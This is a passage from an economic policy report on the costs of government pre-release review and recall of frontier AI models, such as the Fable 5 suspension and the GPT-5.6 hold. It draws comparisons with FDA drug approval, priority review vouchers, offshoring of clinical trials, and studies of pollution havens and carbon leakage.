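The estimates above cover only the sales each company missed while its model was unavailable. A sudden recall can also hurt a company after the model returns. Customers who have lost a model without warning may expect it to happen again, and so keep a second supplier ready or avoid building on that company's best model. A delay announced in advance gives them much less reason to do so.

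Fable 5's customers got no notice of the suspension and no end date. *One Fable was capped, thousands will bloom* reports that on 18 June, six days in, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave the model a 38% chance of returning to American users by 1 July, and put the chance of the ban on foreigners ending by 30 June at about 25%. Both things happened, and the gap lasted 19 days. But a manager who had to choose a model that week could not have known this, and the odds favoured a longer gap. Customers respond to the delay they expect, so an open-ended suspension that turns out to last 19 days can drive away more of them than a fixed wait of 30.

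Foreign customers had the most reason to worry because the order targeted people of every nationality except American, including citizens of allied countries. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it the first known American use of export controls of this kind. After that, any company outside the United States had to consider that it could lose access to an American model overnight, possibly without ever learning why.

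*Quantitative Analysis* reports that advisers and suppliers drew that conclusion at once. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommended that companies check for export-control risk before buying AI services. TrueFoundry warned against depending on one model from one provider, and OpenRouter launched a product that combines several models. OpenRouter profits when customers spread their work across models, so the launch shows that it expected demand for this precaution, not that customers were already taking it. The research firm Forrester judged the direct loss to be limited because three days was too short for companies to build Fable 5 deeply into their systems.

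It is much harder to tell what foreign customers did. Ramp's sample covers only American businesses, and the shares from OpenRouter and Vercel are not broken down by country. Anthropic's worldwide revenue grew so fast between May and July that a mass departure abroad is unlikely, but large companies often buy on long contracts and may not act on their doubts until renewal. A loss of trust could take a year to show up in revenue, so figures up to August cannot rule it out.

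Online discussion gives an early, less reliable sign. *Quantitative Analysis* tracked posts on Hacker News and Reddit, two forums popular with programmers. Anger at the government peaked on the day of the order and then faded. Distrust of Anthropic began to build two days after the order and had exceeded anger at the government by 2 July. Some users mocked the company for warning that such models were dangerous and then suffering when the government agreed. Others called the usage limits on the returned model a bait and switch. People who post on these forums may not decide what their employers buy. Anthropic also chose the usage limits itself, so only part of the distrust can be attributed to the government.

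A review before launch would not have prevented the suspension. In the weeks before 9 June, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, outside firms and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5's safeguards. The government acted on a finding that came later. A 30-day window makes a launch date predictable, but it gives customers little security if officials can still withdraw the model three days after launch without a published standard.

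Anthropic wants such a standard and has proposed scoring each way around a model's safeguards on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first, since other models on the market could do the same things. The company has an obvious interest in a test that it would have passed, and the government did not explain its reasoning in its letter. Still, a published threshold would also help customers judge whether a newly reported flaw was likely to make them lose access to the model.

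OpenAI's customers knew general release was weeks away, but officials approved the companies that could use GPT-5.6 in the meantime, and a business outside the group of 20 might have been competing with one inside it. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not like the government "picking winners and losers". A rule that opened the model to every customer on the same day would remove the advantage of early access without shortening the review.

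Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement between Anthropic and the administration as a fragile truce. In it, Anthropic promised the government more early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, as well as staff to work with the testers and a share of its computing capacity. Anthropic accepted this additional review before release just after one of its models had been recalled, which suggests that it considered an unpredictable withdrawal a greater threat to its business than a longer wait.

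## What drug approval shows about the cost of waiting

The 13-day hold on GPT-5.6 was too short to show what long waits do to an industry. Drug companies have waited months or years for American regulators since the 1960s, and economists have argued about the effects for most of that time.

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. It then applies to the FDA to try the drug on people. These trials usually run in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety in a small group, Phase 2 looks for the right dose and for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Finally the company applies to sell the drug, and FDA reviewers spend most of a year examining the evidence.

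A first human trial can begin 30 days after the company applies unless the FDA objects, much as a developer can launch a model when the 30 days in Executive Order 14409 run out. Sales cannot begin until the FDA approves the drug, however long that takes. Until 1962, sales could also begin unless the FDA objected, usually 60 days after the application. Congress changed the law that year after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Companies then had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and wait for the FDA's explicit approval.

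Every company that sells drugs in the United States must wait for approval there, wherever its laboratories are. While it waits, it can sell a drug in any country that has already approved it. An AI review is more restrictive in this respect if it delays the launch everywhere, as the hold on GPT-5.6 did.

### The drug lag

By the early 1970s, American doctors were complaining that new medicines reached Europe years before they reached the United States, a delay that became known as the drug lag. Wardell's *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973) measured the lag from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Drugs that reached both countries at different times were about twice as likely to reach Britain first. The lag was longest for heart, stomach and lung medicines, diuretics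 and antibacterials. According to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, the FDA approved no new blood-pressure drug between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain.

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of the 1962 law. He used the pattern of earlier years to predict how many drugs companies would have launched without the law, and attributed the shortfall to it. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile in a libertarian magazine, he found that the law had halved the number of new drugs each year and doubled the cost of developing one, without reducing the proportion that did not work. Peltzman put the net cost in avoidable sickness and death at $300 million to $400 million a year.

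The number of innovative drugs did fall, from an average of 50 a year in 1955–60 to 17 a year in 1965–70, according to a Cato Institute essay. But Peltzman's method attributes every change after 1962 to the law. Companies had their own reasons to be more careful after thalidomide, and new drugs also became scarcer in Britain, which had looser rules. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, still concluded that regulation was a major reason drug development became costlier and riskier. The law probably caused a large part of the fall, though less than Peltzman's estimate implies.

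The next table shows that the lag lasted into the 1980s. The second row comes from *The drug lag*, which updates the comparison with Britain, and the third from a Tufts University study described on Econlib, an online economics library.

| Years | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1962–71 | Britain | About twice as many shared drugs arrived first in Britain as in the United States |
| 1977–87 | Britain | The United States was 1.9 years behind, with no improvement in the second half of the period |
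| 1985–86 | All foreign markets | 72% of 46 newly approved drugs had already been on sale abroad, for an average of 5.5 years |

British patients got new drugs earlier but also suffered more toxic side effects from them. The net benefit of faster approval also depends on the drug. In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan found that the fast approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. Patients lose almost nothing by waiting for a drug that does little more than existing ones.

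### How the United States caught up

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA committed to target dates for its decisions. Today it aims to decide on standard applications within ten months and on priority applications, which are for drugs that could be a significant improvement, within six. If the drug has a new active ingredient, the count starts two months after the company applies. During the 1990s the typical review time fell from about two years to about one.

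By the following decade the FDA reviewed drugs faster than its counterparts. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2012) compared its reviews from 2001 to 2010 with those of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and Health Canada. The review times below come from BioCentury's *Study shows FDA faster at reviews than EMA, Health Canada*, and the approval rates come from RAPS (2012), a professional society for regulatory staff.

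| | FDA | EMA | Health Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length of the first review | 303 days | 366 days | 352 days |
| Median total review time | 322 days | 366 days | 393 days |
| Applications approved in the first round | 62% | 96% | 69% |

Among drugs that both the United States and Europe approved, 64% got American approval first. But the FDA was less predictable than the European regulator. It turned down more than a third of applications the first time, and some of its reviews took nearly four years in total, although it approved the cancer drug Gleevec in under 80 days. An AI developer would see the same pattern if testers usually finished on time but sometimes started the review over.

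Review speed explains only part of the reversal. The Fraser Institute's *The Case for Mutual Recognition of Drug Approvals* notes that a drug can reach a country late because the regulator is slow or because the company was slow to apply there. Companies tend to apply first in the United States, where they can charge the most. Among medicines launched in the United States since 2021, fewer than one in five reached Europe in the same year or earlier, according to pharmaphorum's *China's rise in clinical trials is gathering pace* (2026). A large market can therefore impose a demanding review and still be the first place companies want to sell.

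The FDA sped up its reviews while keeping the 1962 requirement that companies prove their drugs work. It did this largely by hiring more reviewers, paid for by industry fees, which is relevant to CAISI because it has only 20 to 30 staff. The fees also gave the industry a financial hold over its regulator, which critics have objected to ever since.

### Which companies lost ground

Most research on the drug lag between Britain and the United States measures harm to patients, who are worse off for each day they wait for a drug they need, whichever company makes it. A delay puts a company behind its rivals only if they wait less, and in the American market they generally did not. The lag is therefore weak evidence about whether American drug companies fell behind British ones.

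American law did put American drug companies at a disadvantage in one way. Until 1986 they generally could not export drugs that the FDA had not approved, so a company that wanted to sell such a drug in Britain had to make it outside the United States. For those sales, the restriction depended on where the drug was made, which gave companies a reason to build factories abroad. An AI rule that also stopped developers from releasing a model in other countries during the review would have a similar effect.

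*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) found clear evidence that some American drug companies lost ground to others under FDA regulation. The paper compared their research productivity with that of British companies to separate the effect of FDA rules from trends that affected everyone. FDA regulation drastically reduced the research productivity of smaller American companies. The productivity of the largest ones fell only moderately, and they apparently gained overall because they sold more once they had fewer competitors.

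The likely reason is that much of the cost of regulation does not depend on a company's size. A large company can spread the cost of a trial over many products and sell other drugs while it waits. A small company may have no income until its first approval. The Cato Institute essay puts the cost of developing a drug at about $24 million in 1976, at least ten times as much as in the early 1960s. Few small companies could afford that. Grabowski and Vernon also found that drug innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies. The difference in resources between large and small companies would also matter in AI if a review covered small developers.

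More recent evidence on medical devices supports the same conclusion. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied cases in which the FDA relaxed its rules for some established types of device but not others. Innovation rose in the types with relaxed rules, most of all among smaller companies with less experience of regulation. More companies entered the market, and prices fell for procedures that used the devices.

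Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first high-risk medical devices of their kind spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in FDA review than later entrants. This implies waits of about 28 months for the first devices and 21 for the later ones. Stern estimated the cost of the extra wait as at least 7% of the total for bringing such a device to market. Densford's *Study: Breakthrough med devices slower to market than blockbuster drugs* gives the amount as $6.7 million out of $94 million.

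The first drugs of their kind got through review 1–2% faster than those that followed. Stern (2013) explained that review therefore lengthens a drug pioneer's time alone on the market but shortens a device pioneer's.

Approval times for medical devices had little to do with how novel the technology was, but they fell meaningfully once the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device. It seems that the first company waits while the regulator works out what to require, and later companies benefit from that work. Anthropic was in a similar position with Mythos, when there was no procedure for a model with such strong cyber abilities.

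A fixed review window limits the pioneer's disadvantage. If a pioneering model's review took the full 30 days and its follower's review was shorter by the same proportion as for medical devices, the follower would wait about 22 days. The pioneer would lose about 8 days of its head start, or about a sixth of GPT-5.5 Pro's 47-day lead over Claude Fable 5. Without a fixed limit, the government could take months to decide what to require of the first model and then clear the second in a week.

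### What companies pay to save a month

Some drug companies can buy a faster review, and the price indicates how much time is worth to them. When the FDA approves a company's treatment for certain diseases, such as rare childhood diseases, it may give the company a priority review voucher. The company can sell the voucher to another company or use it to shorten the target review time for another drug from ten months to six. The FDA still requires the same evidence, and the voucher does not guarantee approval.

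Prices for priority review vouchers have been high. Jazz Pharmaceuticals sold one in 2025 for $200 million, the most in almost a decade, according to BioSpace's *Jazz sells priority review voucher for 200m* (2026). In February 2026 Fortress Biotech and its subsidiary Cyprium agreed to sell one for $205 million (Salgaller, *CRADA Leads to Sale of Rare Pediatric Disease PRV*, 2026). RTTNews' *Denali Monetizes FDA Voucher For $195M* and Fierce Pharma's *Rocket sells priority review voucher for $180M after Kresladi gene therapy approval* report two more sales. The Swedish company Egetis Therapeutics agreed in the autumn to sell one for $190 million.

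A voucher saves four months, so these prices come to $45 million to $51 million a month, or roughly $1.5 million a day. At that rate a 30-day delay costs about $47 million and a 90-day delay about $140 million. These figures are for unusually valuable drugs, since a company would buy a voucher only for a product with large expected sales. Stern's estimate for devices works out at under $1 million a month. Scarcity also affects the price. Congress had let the scheme for childhood diseases lapse when Jazz announced its sale, but BioCentury's *PRVs still pricey despite renewal* (2026) found that prices stayed above $150 million after the scheme was extended to at least 2029.

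Drug companies pay so much for a voucher because a patent ends on a fixed date. A drug's sales usually start slowly, then reach a peak that lasts until cheaper copies arrive. If the drug launches four months late, it reaches its peak four months later but the patent still ends on the same date, so the company loses four months of peak sales. If the drug earned $50 million a month in profit at its peak, the loss would be $200 million. The company would value that loss at less today because the money is years away, which brings it close to the price of a voucher.

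An AI model has a much shorter life than a drug. A drug with 12 years of protected sales loses 0.7% of that time to a 30-day delay. The same delay takes up over 40% of a ten-week head start, the median for the record-setting models of 2025 and 2026. Patents also stop rivals from copying a drug, but nothing stops a rival AI developer from launching an equally good model.

A drug company usually earns nothing from a new drug until approval, while an AI developer can keep selling its previous model during a review and loses only the difference between what the two models would earn. The new model can then earn money until its successor replaces it, so if review delays the successor by the same number of days, the new model recovers some of the selling time it lost.

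In dollars, that difference can still be far larger than a drug company's loss. The high estimate of what the GPT-5.6 hold cost OpenAI is about $28 million a day, some 18 times the daily value of a voucher. At that rate, a 30-day hold would cost the company about 2% of a year's revenue, but a start-up selling its first model would have no such revenue to absorb the loss. Voucher prices show that companies will pay a lot for time, but they can't be used to calculate what a month of delay would cost an AI developer.

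The FDA has also tried giving much faster reviews to selected companies. In June 2025 its then commissioner, Marty Makary, announced a scheme to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two for drugs that served national priorities. The FDA awarded 22 of these vouchers, which companies could not sell, and by November 2026 it had approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months early (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). At the prices companies pay for ordinary vouchers, saving eight months would be worth about $380 million.

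Critics asked whether vouchers this valuable were a reward for companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by lowering prices. Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly, which make competing weight-loss drugs, both won approvals under the scheme, so neither had to wait ten months while the other sold its drug. A third maker without a voucher would have had to wait while both sold theirs. Reuters reported in November that the FDA had shelved the scheme, but the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) denied this. An AI review that moved faster for companies on good terms with the White House would raise the same suspicion, and other companies could lose ground to them even if every wait were short.

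Some drug approvals are fast more because reviewers started early than because they worked quickly. The FDA approved Rasonque, a drug for pancreatic cancer, in August 2026, a month after the company completed its submission (Wu 2026, *Revolution drug heralded as a pancreatic cancer breakthrough cleared by FDA*). McGovern notes that this timing was typical of breakthrough cancer drugs under the FDA's existing procedures. Those procedures let companies submit parts of an application as they finish them, so reviewers can read most of the evidence before the last part arrives. AI testers who start on an early snapshot of a model save time in the same way.

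### What haste costs

Deadlines can also make reviews worse. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008, New England Journal of Medicine) compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline were several times as likely both to leave the market later for safety reasons and to receive the FDA's strongest warning label. Companies withdraw few drugs, so the estimates were very imprecise.

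FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's records did not support the finding. The three researchers corrected their data and stood by their conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues used a fuller set of data and again found that approvals bunched up just before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards.

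Decisions bunch before deadlines because reviewers work towards their target dates. The cause of the safety problems is less certain. Difficult applications take longest, so they are more likely to be undecided as a deadline approaches, and some of those drugs may have been riskier from the start. Economists who studied the speed of reviews, rather than how close each decision came to its deadline, have reached conflicting results. The evidence justifies treating a rushed decision as a warning sign, but it doesn't show how many withdrawals the deadlines caused.

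An FDA reviewer who runs out of time can miss the target date or refuse the application. Testers under Executive Order 14409 cannot hold back a release in either way, because the developer can launch anyway. The German drug authorities did not seriously obstruct thalidomide, but an American reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the US market by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the 60-day clock each time. Letting the developer proceed on a fixed day reduces lost sales, but it also means reviewers cannot delay a release by asking for more data, as Kelsey did.

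### When trials can move abroad

Early trials are the easiest part of drug development to move abroad. A company can run its first human trial in Australia or China, use the results in an application to the FDA, and still sell to Americans. A country's rules on early trials therefore apply to companies that test there, which makes them a closer match for an AI rule that applies to developers that build their models there.

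The American share of this research has fallen quickly. China overtook the United States in share of Phase 1 trials in 2021, according to HHS's *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), the department's plan to bring early research back. By 2024 China had 39% of all newly registered trials. Pharmaphorum reports that China's share of company-funded trials rose from 8.3% in 2018 to 22.5% in 2025, when the United States had 19.5% and Europe 11.6%. Its figures come from a report by the data company IQVIA and EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade body, which is lobbying for looser European rules.

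The FDA's formal 30-day wait does not explain the shift, since HHS acknowledges that it is comparable to the waits in China and Australia. In Australia, a company can use a notification scheme, in which an ethics committee reviews the trial and the company only has to inform the national regulator. HHS says approval there takes 21 to 28 days, and the whole process from final protocol to first trial takes under 70 days.

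Most of the American delay comes before and after the FDA's 30-day wait. Companies that ask the FDA for advice before applying take an average of 380 days from requesting the meeting to submitting the application. *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, compares what appears to be the same 380 days with 220 in China. After the FDA's wait, ethics board approval and hospital contracts can add up to 13 months. The 30 days make up 4% to 7% of the time from the first request to the start of the trial, depending on how long those later steps take.

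The FDA still has some influence over the other 93% or more. HHS admits that the agency has not clearly explained what it needs for a first trial, so companies guess, and many run months of unnecessary studies as a precaution. A company can also wait up to 60 days for a meeting to get the agency's advice. The FDA thinks that clearer requirements could save six to 12 months, many times the length of its formal review. The NSA's classified criteria could similarly lead AI developers to prepare for tests that the government would never have run.

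Cost and speed during the trial matter as well. In the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), a senior official wrote that Phase 1 trials can take up to two years in the United States and nine months in China. Clinical Trials Arena's *US launches Operation Trailblazer to strengthen clinical trials* gives 17 months or more for the United States and seven for China, and puts Chinese costs 32% to 52% lower. China also lets hospital researchers start some trials of advanced treatments, such as cell therapies, with less oversight. Gardner (2026), in *HHS, responding to China’s rise, moves to fast-track early drug research*, also lists heavy state investment among China's attractions.

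Not all of these trials left the United States. Chinese companies ran 32% of the world's industry trials in 2025, more than the share that took place in China, so much of the increase could have come from the growth of China's own drug industry. American companies ran 35%, but the United States hosted only 19.5%, so they do test a great deal abroad. However, large trials have long recruited patients in many countries at once, and these totals do not show how many American trials went to China or why.

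A country's share of drug development can also fall while its number of programmes holds steady or grows. The number of programmes worldwide rose by 82% between 2015 and 2024, from 10,417 to 18,999, according to a JAMA study cited in Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas*. A country whose share fell by a third over those years would still have had about 22% more programmes at the end.

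American companies increasingly buy drugs they might once have developed themselves. HHS reports that global companies spent over $137 billion in 2025 on licences for drugs from China, and pharmaphorum reports that 30% of the new medicines launched that year originated there. Competition from China has displaced research, and it did so while China's formal waiting time was about the same as the American one.

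The government has responded by loosening its own process. In September 2026 the FDA opened a pilot programme that pairs companies with research institutions to prepare first trials faster (Wu 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). By October HHS was considering ending the traditional system of trial phases (Jensen 2026, *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials*). Clearer instructions to companies could remove months of delay without lowering safety standards. Dropping the phases would change how companies show that a drug is safe, and would be closer to regulatory chill if HHS did it mainly out of fear of China.

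A drug can enter human testing sooner in Shanghai than in Boston, but a company that runs its early trials abroad still needs FDA approval before it can sell to Americans. Senior FDA officials warned in 2026 that they would look harder at whether foreign data were reliable, open to inspection and ethically obtained.

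## Whether strict pollution rules move production elsewhere

A steelmaker that moves a mill from Ohio to Mexico no longer has to meet American air standards there, and it can still sell the steel in Ohio. A drug company still needs FDA review if it moves its laboratories. If strict rules drive companies away, the effect should therefore show up among polluting factories.

### Two claims about pollution havens

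A pollution haven is a place that attracts dirty industry because its rules are lax. *Trade, Growth, and the Environment* (Copeland and Taylor, 2004), a review of the research, separates two claims about such places. The weaker claim, called the pollution haven effect, is that when a country tightens its rules, it exports less of the affected goods, or imports more of them, than it otherwise would. The pollution haven hypothesis is the much stronger claim that as trade becomes freer, dirty industry as a whole moves to the countries with the laxest rules.

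Stricter pollution rules can move some production abroad even if freer trade doesn't shift polluting industries to countries with weaker rules, because the cost of complying is only one of many costs. Making paper, steel or chemicals takes a lot of expensive machinery, which gives rich countries an advantage, and rich countries also tend to have the strictest rules. A new rule might reduce Germany's chemical exports and still leave it a major exporter. Copeland and Taylor found good evidence for the first claim, known as the pollution haven effect, and little for the second, the pollution haven hypothesis.

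Taylor (2004), in *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, treated the hypothesis as a chain of steps and showed that research had cast doubt on one or more of them. The argument about AI reviews also depends on a chain of steps. If a review made American developers lose some business abroad, that would resemble the pollution haven effect. President Trump's fear that the technical lead would pass to China is closer to the hypothesis, and evidence of some lost sales would not be enough to support it.

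### Why early studies found so little

For years, economists mostly failed to find evidence that strict pollution rules move production elsewhere. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) reports that a 1995 survey concluded American environmental rules had imposed large costs but had not appreciably changed trade.

The effect of strict pollution rules is hard to measure because governments do not impose them at random. American counties that break air quality standards come under stricter rules, and they often break those standards because they have long been good places for factories to do business. A simple comparison therefore finds many factories in strict counties and suggests that the rules do not deter them. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010), which mainly studied investment abroad, attributes an earlier finding that strict air rules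 did not deter new car plants to this problem.

Smarzynska and Wei (2001), in *Pollution Havens and Foreign Direct Investment*, pointed out that countries with weak environmental rules often have corrupt officials too. Corruption keeps investors away, which can hide any attraction of the weak rules.

Comparing countries' AI rules can mislead in the same way. The United States and China have most of the leading developers, and officials in both countries examine models before release. But governments set up these reviews where the developers already were, so the pattern does not show that reviews are harmless.

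Averages can hide the effect as well. Suppose half of an industry's output is a dirty product with pollution costs of 5% and the other half is a clean product with costs of 1%, for an average of 3%. A new rule raises the dirty product's costs to 7%, and nine-tenths of its production moves abroad. The clean product now makes up most of what remains, so the industry's average cost falls to about 1.5% while its imports rise. A researcher with only the industry averages would conclude that lower pollution costs go with more imports.

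Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, modeled these distortions to correct for them. They studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports (imports minus exports) rose most in the industries whose pollution costs had risen most. In the 20 industries that regulation hit hardest, the rise in net imports that they attributed to pollution costs was more than half as large as the total growth in trade over the period. Simpler methods, without this correction, had found almost no effect in similar data.

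### Which industries move

Ederington and colleagues studied which industries respond to pollution costs by comparing spending on pollution control with net imports for each of 382 American manufacturing industries from 1978 to 1992. They report their results as elasticities, where 0.2 means that a 10% rise in pollution costs goes with a 2% rise in net imports.

| Trade or industry | Elasticity |
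|---|---|
| All industries, trade with all countries | 0.04 |
| All industries, trade with countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | 0.2 |
| An industry of middling mobility | 0.2 |
| An industry in the least mobile fifth on every measure | 0.04 |
| An industry in the most mobile fifth on every measure | 0.32 |

The average for all industries was so small that it could have been due to chance, but the most mobile industries responded eight times as strongly as the least mobile. Even there the change was limited. Pollution control cost the average industry about 1% of what it spent on materials. Doubling that cost would have raised a highly mobile industry's net imports by about 1.5% of its shipments. (The paper's text calls this change a decrease, but its table of estimates shows an increase.)

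Ederington and colleagues measured mobility by the cost of shipping the product, the value of an industry's buildings relative to its sales, and how closely its companies cluster together. The value of the buildings mattered most and was the only measure that remained statistically significant when they tested all three at once. Cement makers score as immobile on both buildings and shipping. By contrast, publishers' buildings are worth little relative to their sales, and office and computing machines were among the cheapest goods to ship.

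Ederington and colleagues also expected the dirtiest industries to react most strongly, since pollution rules cost them the most, but those industries reacted less, if anything. Heavy polluters tend to own expensive plants that they cannot easily abandon, and most of the difference disappeared once the comparison accounted for how easily industries can move. High compliance costs are therefore a poor guide to which companies will leave. Ederington and colleagues thought the same reasoning should hold for any kind of regulation, though they tested only pollution rules.

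### Factories under the Clean Air Act

The American Clean Air Act created something close to an experiment for economists. Under its 1970 and 1977 amendments, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for several air pollutants. In areas where a pollutant exceeds its limit, factories that emit it face much stricter rules than the same kind of factory elsewhere.

*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) uses 1.75 million records of individual plants from 1967 to 1987. It compares polluting plants with clean plants in the same county, and the same plant in years with and without strict rules. This separates the effect of the rules from local slumps. When the recession of 1980–82 hit Pittsburgh, for example, clean and polluting factories both shrank, so the method does not attribute the whole decline to the rules.

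In the first 15 years, counties under strict rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries compared with other counties, along with $37 billion of capital and $75 billion of output. The job losses equalled 3.4% of all manufacturing employment. They could plausibly be anywhere from 118,000 to 1,065,000, and the ranges for capital and output include zero.

The estimate cannot show how many of those jobs left the United States. If a company moves 100 jobs from a strict county to a lax one, the gap between the two counties grows by 200, so the method counts the move twice even though the country has lost no jobs. Greenstone doubted that all the lost jobs had moved within the country, because many of these plants are expensive to move and a lax county could come under strict rules later.

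Later research revised the estimated timing of the losses. In *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy*, Cropper, Hu and colleagues (2025) noted that Greenstone and others had inferred from air monitor readings which counties were under strict rules before 1978. The EPA applied its rules to whole regions in those years, so a clean county could fall under strict rules because of a dirty neighbour. Using the official lists, they found no significant effect on employment or air quality before 1978. After 1978 they found a loss of about 500,000 jobs, close to Greenstone's total but over a shorter period.

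In 1978, the EPA began to judge each county separately, and new plants in strict counties faced tougher requirements, including a duty to offset any pollution they added. The number of counties under strict rules for soot and dust fell from 2,069, about two-thirds of the total, to 433, which left companies many more places to go. Cropper and colleagues note that rules can hardly steer growth towards places with cleaner air when most places are under the same strict rules. Their results cannot separate the effect of having more places to go from that of the tougher requirements, but both are relevant to AI. Companies don't move to avoid a rule that requires little of them, and a strict rule moves more companies when they have somewhere else to go.

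Hanna looked for moves abroad, which Greenstone could not observe. The study followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and compared companies that had many plants under strict air rules to others in the same industry. The rules led affected companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%.

Those percentages start from a small base. In the 2006 working paper, Hanna put the extra foreign assets at about 0.6% of the multinationals' domestic assets in polluting industries. American rules pushed some production abroad, as the haven effect predicts, but the companies did not favour poor countries with weak environmental laws, contrary to the haven hypothesis.

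Some companies in the study could escape the rules by moving to another county, so a rule covering the whole United States equally might push more companies abroad. Hanna therefore regarded the estimates as a lower bound. A developer that wanted to escape a national AI review by moving would have to go abroad.

### What European managers said they would do

In 2005 the European Union began charging large emitters of carbon dioxide through its Emissions Trading System. Companies need a permit for each tonne they emit. The EU limits the number of permits, and companies can trade them. Economists call it carbon leakage when such a price cuts emissions in one country and raises them in another, for example because a cement maker moves.

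Industries warned that they would leave the EU if they had to buy all their permits, and in 2009 the EU agreed to keep giving many of them free permits. A sector qualified if permits would cost more than 5% of the value it added to its materials and trade with countries outside the EU exceeded 10% of its market. It also qualified if either figure was above 30%. Most of the eligible sectors qualified because they traded a lot, and most of those emitted little carbon. Sectors that did not qualify would gradually have to buy most of their permits, but they accounted for only about 15% of industrial emissions covered by the permit system.

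Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2014), in *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk*, tested whether these companies were likely to leave. In 2009 their team telephoned managers of 761 manufacturers in six countries and asked whether carbon prices would force the company to move part of its production elsewhere or close the site. Managers had a reason to exaggerate, because a company that seemed about to leave might get free permits. The interviewers therefore held an open conversation and scored the answers afterwards, without telling managers about the scoring.

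The scale ran from 1, meaning no harm, to 5, meaning complete closure, with 3 meaning that a company would move at least 10% of production or jobs. The average score was 1.87 overall and 2.14 among companies already in the carbon market. The average company did not expect to close and leave Europe in any industry. Makers of fuels, glass, iron and steel, and other mineral products were the most exposed.

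Martin and colleagues also asked how the answer would change if the company got free permits for 80% of its emissions. For most companies it would not change, because they would stay without the permits or the permits would not be enough to keep them. The EU's plan gave away permits for 52% of emissions. Martin and colleagues calculated that the EU could have given away only 1.6% without putting more jobs at risk, if it had given the permits to the companies whose decisions they would change. Allowing for sampling error, the figure could be as high as 7%. To hold the risk of leakage steady instead, the EU would have needed to give away 13%.

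These percentages depend on how the researchers turned scores into probabilities. For example, they assumed that a company with a score of 3 had a 10% chance of leaving. But the gap between 52% and 1.6% is so large that different assumptions would probably not close it. The EU weakened its rule for a whole group of industries because of a threat that only some of the companies were likely to carry out.

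### Whether companies left

Studies of companies' actual behavior mostly agree with the interviews. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) tested whether the carbon contained in Europe's imports rose as carbon costs rose. It used four measures of how strict the EU ETS was and found no evidence of leakage. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) examined where multinational companies emit, since they can shift work between their own sites without building new ones. It found little sign of a shift away from Europe.

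Wang and Kuusi, however, concluded in *Trade flows, carbon leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System* that some leakage had occurred. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them.

The early carbon market was a weak test because most industrial companies got their permits free and the price was low, at about €6 a tonne in 2016. Then the EU unexpectedly agreed to cancel surplus permits. The price reached €25 by the end of 2018 and roughly quadrupled again after further reforms in 2020 and 2021.

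De Jonghe, Mulier and colleagues, in *Climate regulation, firm emissions, and green takeovers*, used this jump to study 2,207 companies between 2013 and 2023. They compared companies with high emissions for their size with low emitters in the same industry. After 2017 the high emitters cut emissions by 13% relative to the others, and their revenue did not fall behind. They were no more likely than before to buy companies outside the area the carbon market covers.

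That is better evidence than the early studies offer, but it has gaps. If the high price hurt every company in an industry equally, a comparison within the industry would not show the harm. A company can also shift production abroad by building a plant there instead of buying one. And manufacturers, the companies most able to move, still received many free permits. In January 2026 the EU began to phase these out, according to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, so manufacturers have yet to face the full price.

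### Charging imports as well

As the EU phases out free permits, it is trying to prevent leakage by charging for the carbon emitted in making imported goods as well as those made in Europe. Since 1 January 2026, its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has applied to importers of goods such as steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser who bring in at least 50 tonnes a year. If a steelmaker moves abroad to escape the carbon price, importers will owe a similar charge on the steel it sells in Europe.

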